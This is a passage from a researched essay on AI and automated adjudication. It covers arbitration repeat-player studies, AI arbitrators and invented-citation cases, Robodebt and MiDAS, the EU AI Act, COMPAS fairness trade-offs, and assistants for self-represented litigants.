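Lisa Bingham, a legal scholar then at Indiana University, studied 270 of the association's awards in *Employment Arbitration: The Repeat Player Effect* (1997). Employees won something in 71% of cases against employers that appeared only once in the sample, but in 16% of cases against employers that appeared more than once. They recovered 48% of what they had demanded from one-time employers and 11% from repeat employers. The sample was small, and repeat employers were a minority of it.

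Colvin's later, much larger study covered 3,945 cases, of which 1,213 ended in an award. Employees won 31.6% of the time against one-time employers and 16.9% against repeat employers. The gap does not show that arbitrators were biased, because large employers may have better lawyers and records, or internal complaint procedures that settle the strongest claims before arbitration.

Colvin therefore also looked at cases in which the same employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once. Employees won 12.0% of these, compared with 23.4% of other cases. Colvin and Gough's *Individual Employment Arbitration in the United States* (2015) examined 2,802 awards and also found that employers did better with arbitrators they had used before, after controlling for other differences between cases. This is closer to evidence of favouritism, but employers may also reappoint arbitrators who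 already tend to agree with them.

The effect also appears beyond employment. In *After the Revolution* (2015), Horton and Chandrasekher examined 4,839 consumer arbitrations and found that companies with the most cases did particularly well.

Research on disputes between investors and brokers shows how a company can benefit from choosing arbitrators without corrupting any of them. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018) studied roughly 9,000 cases in which both sides received a random list of arbitrators and could reject some of them. Some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others favoured consumers. The industry-friendly ones were about 40% more likely to be selected, because firms knew more about the arbitrators' records than investors did. The economists argued that competition for appointments also pushes all arbitrators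 towards the industry's side.

### Whether AI removes the advantage or moves it

Using the same AI arbitrator in every case would remove part of this problem. It would have no incentive to seek another appointment, and a company couldn't choose a more favorable arbitrator from a list. The human arbitrator who signs the award would still have a reason to please the company, but the association could assign these reviewers at random.

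The competition could then move to arbitration providers. A company chooses the provider in its contract, so a provider that loses a large retailer or bank loses thousands of cases at once. Providers could compete by offering models that are strict about paperwork, which tends to suit companies, or by setting low default awards. Any leaning in a provider's model would affect all of its cases, not just the share that a single human arbitrator would hear.

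This has happened with human arbitrators. In 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, an American company, alleging that it had hidden financial ties to the debt collection industry. According to the lawsuit, the Forum handled 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006. Within days of being sued, it agreed to stop taking consumer cases. Public Citizen had reported in *The Arbitration Trap* (2007) that businesses won 94% of more than 19,000 cases decided by the Forum's arbitrators in California. That rate alone is weak evidence of bias, since creditors also win most debt cases in court, but the alleged ties gave consumers good reason to distrust the Forum.

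Training data could also preserve the old advantage. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that a model trained on past awards may reproduce the patterns in them. A model trained on the employment awards that Colvin studied could learn to predict that large employers will win, even without data on which companies appoint arbitrators often. If large employers won because they had better cases, its predictions would be partly accurate on average but still unfair to a worker with a strong claim.

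The association already sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on its own submission. According to Quinn Emanuel, it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator. It could help a self-represented person decide whether a claim is worth bringing. But a company could also use it to test its standard arguments, and the persuadability experiments suggest this could affect close cases.

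### Challenging an award

The loser in a court case can usually appeal on the ground that the judge got the law wrong, but the loser in an American arbitration usually can't. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrator showed bias, misbehaved or exceeded the powers the contract gave, but it generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to set aside an award.

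In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first American case about an arbitrator's use of ChatGPT, a customer accused the arbitrator of relying on it to decide a dispute with the games company Valve. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000. State courts may still hear such challenges, but people with small claims are the most likely to have an AI arbitrator and often cannot get a federal court to review its decision.

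In a larger case in Quebec, a sole arbitrator dismissed a claim for CAD 1,225,000 against a public health authority because it was brought too late. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 after finding that every legal authority in it was invented, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The arbitrator later said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The court concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator.

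But the court rejected the claimants' other argument because an error of law is not grounds for annulling an award in that jurisdiction. If the AI had cited real cases but misapplied them, the claimants would probably have had no remedy. The invented citations were also the main evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI. As models invent fewer cases, improper delegation will be harder to prove, even if arbitrators delegate more.

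English law could be harsher towards people without lawyers. A party who takes part in an arbitration without objecting to a problem can lose the right to object later if reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Mayer Brown warns that this may apply to an opponent's invented citations, because checking a citation takes only minutes, at least for a lawyer with a legal database. The rule would not apply if the arbitrator introduced an invented case in the final award.

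A California law signed on 30 September 2026 prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Reed Smith (2026) thought that an earlier draft would stop California arbitrations from using the association's system, but this is uncertain because the same draft made arbitrators responsible for the whole award even if AI had helped with the decision, which assumes that some help is allowed. The association can argue that its human arbitrators decide and the AI only prepares the material. A court might still find that an arbitrator who starts from the AI's analysis and draft has already delegated part of the decision. Federal arbitration law may also override a state ban that goes too far.

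### Robodebt

People can at least refuse to sign some contracts, but Australians who had received welfare payments could not opt out of Robodebt. This government scheme began in 2015 and used tax records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. Robodebt divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as their actual earnings in each. If this made their benefits look too high, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not respond, or could not produce old payslips, was issued a debt.

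The following example is invented and simplifies the benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. She can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
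| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due, using averaged income | not claimed | A$50 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the averaged figures show an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,850. The method works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people on benefits often have casual jobs or move in and out of work.

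Before the scheme, officials checked discrepancies by hand and often asked employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week, mostly by leaving out the checks and making recipients find the evidence.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or about 88%, which suggests that people rarely contested these debts successfully.

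They had several reasons not to appeal. The letters did not clearly explain the averaging, so people could not see the error. Many had thrown away payslips from years before, or their employer had closed. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of the debt from a private debt collector. Others assumed the government's figures were right. A person who suspected a mistake still had to decide whether to spend weeks disputing a debt of perhaps A$2,000 without a lawyer.

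Some people appealed and won, but their victories protected hardly anyone else. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, and the government did not appeal to the level where it did. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government recalculated the debt as zero, and her case ended without a ruling on the method. This is very close to what Galanter called playing for rules, with the state as the repeat player.

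A second challenger, Deanna Amato, kept her case going with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt. It stopped relying on averaging alone and later promised refunds. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and reported that government lawyers had warned about the method's legality in 2014, before the scheme began. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

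### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared what unemployed people had reported with employers' records and treated some differences as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period when they had worked for only part of it.

MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding a job. If they did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the system found them guilty of fraud with no human involved. They had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and 12% interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds without first going to court.

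The state later reviewed these findings, and Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018). Of the 40,195 findings of fraud that the system made alone, 85% were wrong. Another 22,589 involved a person to some degree, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

People had 30 days to appeal, but many did not see the notice and learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, often after the deadline. The notices also gave little explanation, so even someone who read one in time might not know which week or employer was in dispute. An innocent person who was told they owed several thousand dollars had to find a lawyer soon after being out of work.

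The agency stopped making fully automatic findings of fraud in 2015, after claimants and a union sued in federal court. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Robodebt and MiDAS applied simple rules that people had written, and officials could have made the same errors by hand, though more slowly. Neither system used anything like a modern language model. A good language model might have flagged that annual income is weak evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, or requested a payslip. But it would not have corrected a notice sent to an abandoned account, or a government's decision to make the recipient prove the debt wrong.

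### What human review has to include

The 44% error rate in Michigan shows that involving a person does not guarantee a real check. Gorer warns that an arbitrator given an AI draft may review it instead of deciding independently, because people tend to accept a machine's conclusions even when they contain errors. A fluent draft with reasons is probably harder to reject than a risk score, since the reviewer has to identify what it omits.

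Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence. Someone who approves 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is barely enough to read a short decision and far too little to read the evidence behind it. An arbitrator in a documents-only case should have much more time, but some of the promised savings must come from the arbitrator's hours. The review may be as good as before if the arbitrator only spends less time writing, but if the arbitrator also reads less, the parties pay less and get a weaker check.

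The person affected needs reasons specific enough to answer. Someone told "We assumed you earned A$1,000 in the fortnight ending 14 March" can reply that they had no job then, but "Our records show a discrepancy" gives them nothing specific to dispute. The reviewer also has to be able to change the result and order a refund, without being penalised for disagreeing with the system too often.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether human review of an AI's drafts works. If a reviewer changes only 2% of the drafts, the AI may be excellent or the reviewer may not be reading them. A court or arbitration provider could find out by occasionally giving reviewers drafts with deliberate errors, then correcting those errors before anyone receives the decision. The parties have few ways to enforce careful review afterwards. Akin Gump notes that the American Arbitration Association's rules exclude arbitrators'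 liability.

A right to appeal can also create inequality if one side uses it much more than the other. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 disputes between a company and its customers and makes 100 mistakes, 50 against each side. The company's staff check every loss and successfully appeal 45 of the 50 wrong ones, while only five of the 50 wronged customers appeal successfully. The remaining mistakes are five against the company and 45 against customers, so errors that were evenly split now fall on customers nine times as often. Automatic human review of decisions against self-represented people would avoid much of this, though it would cost more.

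### A machine for the poor and a judge for the rich

Gorer also expects that high-value disputes might keep traditional arbitration, with long human deliberation, while low-value ones go to AI. Price and efficiency favor this split, because saving $30,000 matters little in a dispute over $50 million. But a small sum can matter more to a poor person than a large one does to a company. Losing $2,000, for example, can lead to a tenant's eviction.

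Another objection applies even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than judges. A hearing before a judge shows that the state takes a person's account seriously. If rich people continue to get such hearings and poor people do not, the poor may reasonably feel that the state values them less.

Supporters of AI adjudication reply that most poor defendants get no attention from a judge now, because their cases end by default. An AI that read every claim, requested missing documents from the creditor and rejected debts that were too old would give these cases more scrutiny than they get now. People who never sue because it costs too much would also gain from a cheap decision, even an imperfect one.

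As with chatbots and lawyers, this reply holds when AI fills a gap but not when it replaces a person. Robodebt removed checks by officials, and many of the people it harmed would have been better off under the slower system. Depending on its budget, a court could use the same technology to read default cases and give its judges more time for contested hearings, or to decide the contested cases and employ fewer judges.

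### How fair people find AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested the intuition that only a human can give someone a fair day in court. They asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings in short stories about a consumer's refund, bail and a criminal sentence. They varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge reached the decision.

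Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges when everything else was the same. But AI judges seemed fairer when they offered a hearing or an understandable decision, and an AI judge that offered both could seem about as fair as a human who offered neither. Participants seemed to prefer humans more because they thought humans decided accurately and carefully than because they thought only a human could understand a party's point of view. If so, the gap could shrink as people see AI systems perform well.

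Other experiments found more resistance. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) included two experiments with 1,822 people. Participants expected an algorithm to be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. A divorcing parent might therefore avoid an AI court that a supplier with an unpaid invoice would be willing to use.

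How fair people consider AI in court also seems to depend on the stage at which it is used. In *Algorithms in the Court*, Barysė and Sarel (2024) surveyed people about four stages of a judge's work. Respondents generally thought it fairer to use algorithms for gathering information than for the later stages. The association's AI arbitrator covers most of the process, including the draft decision, so its users may find it less acceptable than a tool that only organises documents.

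In all these studies, people judged imaginary cases in which they had nothing to lose. The studies also compared AI with a human judge who gives a full hearing, which makes the current system look better than it is. A debtor facing a default judgment might rate an AI hearing differently if the alternative were no hearing.

People can also feel fairly treated when they have not been. A language model can easily provide a polite hearing and clear reasons, but those reasons may not reflect what drove its decision. A company that chose the AI judge could improve customers' ratings this way without changing how often they win. Satisfaction surveys therefore need to be combined with checks on whether the decisions were right.

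### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on AI in courts. It classes a system as "high-risk" if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Akin Gump points out that the category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. It does not cover purely administrative work such as scheduling or removing names from judgments. The Act's introductory text adds that AI may support judges, but humans must still make the final decision.

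The developer has most of the duties. It has to manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system, keep it accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A court that uses the system has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision.

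These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for courts and other listed uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a person whose case involves AI must rely mainly on older rights, such as the right to a fair trial and rights under data protection law.

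The EU's AI Act might not cover another Robodebt. It lists systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual income by 26. The EU's data protection law limits important decisions made solely by automated means, however simple the software is.

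## What a fair AI adjudicator would have to do

The EU's AI Act requires accuracy, explanations and human oversight, but it doesn't define a fair result between two unequal parties. Researchers have argued most about the fairness of COMPAS, the commercial risk score in the Loomis case. Their debate was about race rather than money, but it exposed a conflict between reasonable definitions of fairness that also arises in debt and eviction cases.

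### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, and counts a new arrest as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
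| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica, a news organisation, called the tool biased because of the first two rows. A Black defendant who stayed out of trouble was nearly twice as likely as a similar white defendant to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, now called Equivant, relied on the last row. A higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that the tool looked this way to its customers, mainly judges, but very different to the people it had wrongly classified.

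Both were right, because they calculated different rates for the same group of people. Northpointe calculated what share of those rated higher-risk reoffended, while ProPublica calculated what share of those who did not reoffend had been rated higher-risk.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but barely changes the error rates that started the dispute.

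### Why the two tests conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool usually cannot pass both tests. The reason is an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people the tool rated high risk who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

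The formula comes from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, and for each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 70% of the people it flags reoffend (a positive predictive value of 0.7), and it fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend (a false negative rate of 0.3). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with 150 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 90 of the 700 who don't, so its false positive rate is about 13%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely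 to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a score that indicated the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups had to produce unequal error rates of some kind.

A designer can choose which inequality to accept. In the example, the designer could cut the first group's false positive rate to 13% and keep its PPV at 0.7, but the tool would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. The designer could instead set a different cut-off for each group, but then flagged people in one group would be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the other. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice, but in the United States a cut-off explicitly based on race would probably face a legal challenge.

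The base rates are uncertain because they count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a parallel result for scores expressed as probabilities. It considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in every group, the average score among reoffenders should be the same in every group, and so should the average among non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so a court can't avoid the conflict by going back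 to judges.

### When the two sides are opponents

In a debt case, money that a court wrongly takes from the debtor goes to the creditor, whereas wrongly jailing one defendant over a risk score does nothing for another defendant. Every error in a debt case therefore benefits one of the parties, and if that party is a repeat player, it has a reason to preserve whatever caused the error.

The formula also applies to debt claims if "reoffends" is replaced with "owes the money". In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 debt claims are valid, and the court grants 855 of those along with 45 of the 100 invalid ones. 95% of the claims it grants are valid, and it wrongly refuses only 5% of valid claims, but 45% of the people who owed nothing lose their cases.

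Something like this may be happening in practice. Worledge and colleagues, the Stanford team behind the program for checking default judgments, examined 100 randomly chosen requests for such judgments and found six that the court should have refused outright. The court had refused none of the 100 on the grounds they checked. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a court could describe this record as 94% correct when it had protected none of the six people who most needed the check.

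The usual tests for bias would miss this. The Stanford team replaced the debtors' names in 155 case files with names typical of different races and genders, and the program's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. That result is reassuring about race and gender, but the test compared debtors only with other debtors, not with the companies suing them.

For an AI adjudicator, being fair to both sides of such a case could mean at least four things: applying the law as written, giving the same result whichever side has the better advocate, making errors equally often against one-shotters and repeat players, or helping the weaker side find its case.

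### Applying the law as written

A judge who follows the rules strictly gives a poor party the full benefit of any rule that protects them. California, for example, requires a debt buyer to prove the balance, the date of the last payment and every change of ownership since the bank wrote off the debt. An AI that enforced these requirements in every case would help debtors more than a sympathetic judge with four minutes per file.

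In states where the debtor has to raise the time limit as a defence, an AI that applied the rule faithfully could detect that a debt was too old and still order the debtor to pay if the debtor did not raise it. The same software would therefore protect debtors in some states but not in others, depending on whom the legislature had made responsible for raising the time limit.

Repeat players also help write the law, as Galanter argued. The Engstroms report that plaintiffs won 70% of the civil cases that federal courts decided in 1985, but 40% or less in recent decades. Changes in which cases settle could explain much of this decline. But if some of it comes from rules that defendants lobbied or litigated for, an AI that applied those rules perfectly would preserve the defendants' gains.

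Posner and Saran conclude that whether a rule-following AI is a better or worse judge depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for. One practical reason to prefer a strict AI is that an AI that bent rules whenever they seemed unjust would apply its developer's idea of injustice to every case it decided, and the losing party might never learn what that idea was. Legislatures are a safer place to correct bad rules, although poor debtors have little influence there either.

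### The same result whoever argues

It seems unfair that a tenant can lose because the landlord's lawyer writes better. But if an AI judge is scored on how little the quality of each side's writing affects its decisions, it can also score well by deciding almost at random or ignoring the arguments.

Suttle and Lillis measured how easily advocates sway AI judges. They base their study on the principle that a judge must hear both sides. Lawyers now mostly treat this principle as a matter of fairness to the parties, but in its classical form it was also meant to help the judge reach the right answer, since each side knows things the other would rather leave out. Hearing the parties has little value if nothing they say could change the result.

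Under a more useful standard, the AI's decision would change if a lawyer found a receipt or a relevant precedent, but not if the lawyer only worded the same points better. A court could test this by rewriting real submissions in plain or clumsy language, keeping the content the same, and checking whether the AI's decisions changed. Even an AI that passed would leave much of the gap between people with and without lawyers, because people without lawyers also lose by leaving out facts and defences.

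The effect of argument order can be tested too. According to National Magazine's *Making sure they are heard*, a speaker on Canadian tribunals suggested letting the self-represented party speak last. With an AI judge, this could help or harm that party, depending on the model. Of the 20 model configurations that Suttle and Lillis tested, three significantly favoured whichever side came first and five favoured whichever came second. A court could instead run each case in both orders and send it to a human judge if the results differed. In Suttle and Lillis's hard cases, the results would have differed at least 11% of the time, even with the most stable model.

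### Making errors equally often

Equal error rates would address the inequality most directly, but "equal" can mean two things when most claims are valid. Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 debt claims are valid, and compare three courts.

| Court | Creditors who wrongly lose | Debtors who wrongly lose | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 45 of 900 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 50 |
| Equal numbers | 25 of 900 (3%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 50 |
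| Grants every claim | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100 |

Equal error rates seem fairer than equal numbers of errors, because each party who deserves to win then has the same chance of winning. Creditors could object that, if 90% of claims are valid, equal rates produce nine mistakes against creditors for each one against a debtor. But equal numbers would put debtors with a good defence at far greater risk of losing. There is even a case for a lower error rate against debtors, since a debt buyer can spread a loss over thousands of accounts, while a debtor may lose part of each month's wages. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a court that granted every claim would still be right 90% of the time.

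All of this assumes that someone knows which claims are valid. ProPublica could wait two years and see who was arrested, but no similar event shows who should have won a contract dispute.

Reviewers can come close to agreeing on routine questions about documents. Worledge and colleagues had three law students check each of 200 debt files against a list of requirements and took the majority view. Pairs of reviewers agreed 97% of the time on whether the file proved who owned the debt, but only 85% of the time on the date of the last payment and the time limit, which is one of a debtor's most valuable defences.

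Reviewers see only the file, so a court would have to contact a random sample of the debtors who never answered to find out whether any had already paid. The hard appeals that Suttle and Lillis used had no accepted answers, so there was no way to count errors. A court could therefore audit error rates fairly well in default judgments, but not in disputes over an ambiguous law or a witness's honesty.

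### What past judgments teach

Developers could avoid this work by treating past judgments as the right answers and training a model to predict them. In debt cases, the model would mostly learn what happens when defendants don't respond. Pew Charitable Trusts found that courts resolved more than 70% of debt suits by default in the places with data for the 2010s.

*Default Justice* (McGlazer, 2023), a student research project at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that defendants won 57% of debt cases when they had a lawyer and 1% when they did not. Defendants won under 3% of cases overall, so a model that always predicted they would not win would have been right more than 97% of the time without reading any documents.

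A more careful model might learn that people without lawyers lose. It would be absurd to decide against them for that reason, even though the forecast would be accurate. Lawyers probably choose stronger cases, so the gap between 57% and 1% overstates how much they help. But some unrepresented defendants must have lost cases that a lawyer would have won, and the model would treat those losses as correct. Removing information about who had a lawyer from the data would not solve the problem, because a file with no answer or evidence from the defendant reveals much the same thing.

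Leaving out default judgments would remove the most misleading examples, but the remaining contested cases come from an unusual minority of defendants. The Stanford team relabeled its cases from scratch because the court's decisions reflected how little time its staff had. Each reviewer spent an average of 14 minutes per case, which is feasible for a few hundred cases but not for millions.

Past judgments can also be a poor guide to new claims even when they are correct. Charlotte Alexander, in a chapter of Engstrom's book on legal technology, gives the example of a 2005 California Supreme Court case in which a woman sought child support from her former female partner for twins they had planned together. The statute referred to a mother and a father, and no earlier California case had settled the question. The court built a new rule from decisions about other kinds of families and ordered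 the partner to pay. Software that rated claims by the success of similar ones would have given this claim a very low score. If lawyers relied on such scores to choose clients, courts would hear fewer new arguments and the law would change more slowly.

Alexander wrote before the current generation of models and doubted that software could reason by analogy as the court had. Today's language models can, so the warning now applies mainly to systems trained to predict outcomes. A model that reads the statute and the evidence without being trained on who won is less likely to copy old defaults. It may still have absorbed some of that pattern from the legal text it learned from, so a court should test it on files for which reviewers have established the right answer.

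### Helping the weaker side find its case

To help the weaker party find its case, an AI adjudicator would have to do more than wait for the parties to present their arguments. Some human judges already do this. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge actively helps establish the facts. German civil judges leave the parties to supply the evidence, but the law requires them to ask about gaps in a party's account and point out issues the party has overlooked.

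British tribunals, which decide matters such as benefits and immigration, have moved some way in this direction. *Handling unrepresented or poorly represented parties* (Cuthbert, 2011) advises them to be "interventionist and enabling" when a party has no lawyer or a poor one, but not to take over the party's case or start new arguments for them. In 2006, the Canadian Judicial Council adopted principles on self-represented litigants, which make judges and courts partly responsible for helping people understand and present their cases (Ma, Hadjis and colleagues, 2015, *A National Survey of Tribunal Responsiveness to Self-Represented Parties*).

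Judges find it hard to draw the line between helping and taking sides. Lewis (2009) describes research by Robert Thomas, which found that most UK asylum judges preferred the adversarial approach but were not entirely comfortable with it, partly because they wanted to ask questions that would fill gaps in the evidence. Many debtors need to be told when a claim against them is too old, but even in Germany, the highest civil court held in 2003 that a party can have a judge removed for apparent bias for telling the defendant this.

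An AI could make this help more even-handed by asking the same questions in every case, such as when the debtor last paid and whether the debt buyer can prove that it owns the account. A fixed list is harder to attack as favouritism than a question a judge thinks of during a hearing. But a list can't cover everything, and current models often fail to ask for the key fact.

Fairness is harder when one party is absent. LawNow describes hearings at a Canadian appeals commission where a self-represented person attends and the employer does not. The panel still has to limit its help, because the absent employer remains a party and can appeal. The same principle should protect an absent debtor, since a court that takes the creditor's word because nobody objects is in effect helping the creditor.

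Tribunals can also separate the person who helps from the person who decides, so that the helper can take sides without making the judge partial. Canadian Lawyer's *Adjudicative tribunals can be fixed* reports that several Canadian tribunals already have "navigators", staff who guide people without lawyers, and suggests using software as well. AI would make this separation cheap. One system could work for a tenant and look for every available defence, while another decided the case and saw only what the tenant chose to submit.

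The court would still have to decide who gets the helper. A landlord with one flat may be poorer than the tenant they are suing, and a freelancer may be suing a large company. Offering the helper to any individual without a lawyer would be simpler than measuring wealth, and it would cover people who rarely go to court, whether they are suing or being sued.

Active tribunals have not removed the need for representation. *Representation at Tribunals*, a review of a study based on case files, interviews and observation, reports that specialist representation increased people's chances of success even in these less formal settings. Representatives may have taken the stronger cases. But if the finding is right, a friendly judge who asks questions only partly replaces someone who prepares the case beforehand.

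### Whether an assistant serves its user or the court

A helper provided by courts raises the question of whose interests it should serve. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a discussion paper from a subcommittee on AI and self-represented parties, proposes a ranking of the relevant values. The overall goal is justice, understood as closing the gap in access to justice. The paper treats the integrity of the courts as a precondition, but warns that rules that put integrity above everything else tend to protect courts at the expense of the people who use them.

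The paper measures equality by how well a tool works for its least advantaged user. If a tool requires so many checks that only a confident English speaker with time to spare can complete them, it is unequal even if the rules are the same for everyone. Privacy is close to an absolute requirement in cases about immigration, domestic violence or housing, where a leak could lead to deportation or physical danger.

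The paper also says that an assistant should help people take part in their own cases rather than aim for the best outcome. A tool built to maximise results might push a tenant to settle when the tenant, fully informed, would rather fight. Helping the tenant take part respects that choice, but in the Arizona trial some tenants who got self-help materials seem to have lost their homes by fighting instead of paying. The paper acknowledges that advice can be procedurally correct but strategically unwise. An assistant can reduce this danger by telling the tenant what usually happens to people who refuse to settle, and what evidence the tenant would need to do better.

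The interests of the user and the court differ most when the truth would hurt the user. Suppose a debtor tells the assistant that the debt is real but the creditor seems to have lost the contract. An assistant that served the court might urge the debtor to admit the debt, while one that served only the debtor might help invent a story about never having opened the account. A lawyer could do neither, but could make the creditor prove its claim. The same rule would suit an AI assistant, because it gives the debtor the protection richer people already buy and still forbids lying to the court.

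An assistant of this kind must keep conversations confidential, because if the creditor could demand a copy, the debtor would be safer saying nothing. The Colorado paper treats confidentiality as an unsettled question for the state's Supreme Court or legislature. Until one of them settles it, a court that recommends an assistant should at least warn people, before they use it, that what they type may not be confidential.

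Serving the user can also conflict with the court's interest in avoiding weak cases, because a user can gain from filing one if the defendant will pay to end it, as some will. Lawyers are not allowed to bring frivolous claims, and an assistant could follow the same rule. But an assistant that discouraged every doubtful claim would save the court time while harming people like the mother in California, whose claim had no precedent.

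Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* that the EU's AI Act classes systems for judges as high-risk, which subjects them to stricter rules, but not systems that give legal advice to citizens. This difference is hard to justify from the point of view of a tenant, who can lose a home through bad advice as easily as through a bad judgment. However, strict rules for advice systems might also remove the only free advice the tenant can get.

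### Being heard

The Colorado paper also lists respect, and says that people without lawyers are not problems for the courts to process efficiently. The psychologist Tom Tyler has spent decades studying how much such treatment matters. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedure had been fair than on whether they got what they wanted. Tyler's later work emphasises four things that make a procedure seem fair: a chance to tell one's side, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment, and a belief that the person in charge is trying to do right.

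These findings come mostly from surveys about human officials, and they explain why people accept decisions, not whether the decisions are correct.

Even so, procedure needs its own tests. *LLMs on Trial* notes that earlier evaluations of language models focused on the fairness of results and overlooked procedure. A tenant has not had a hearing if the written reasons would be the same whatever the tenant wrote, even if they are polite. A court could test whether an AI judge considers what the parties say by adding a relevant point to one party's statement and checking that the reasons respond to it, even when the result stays the same.

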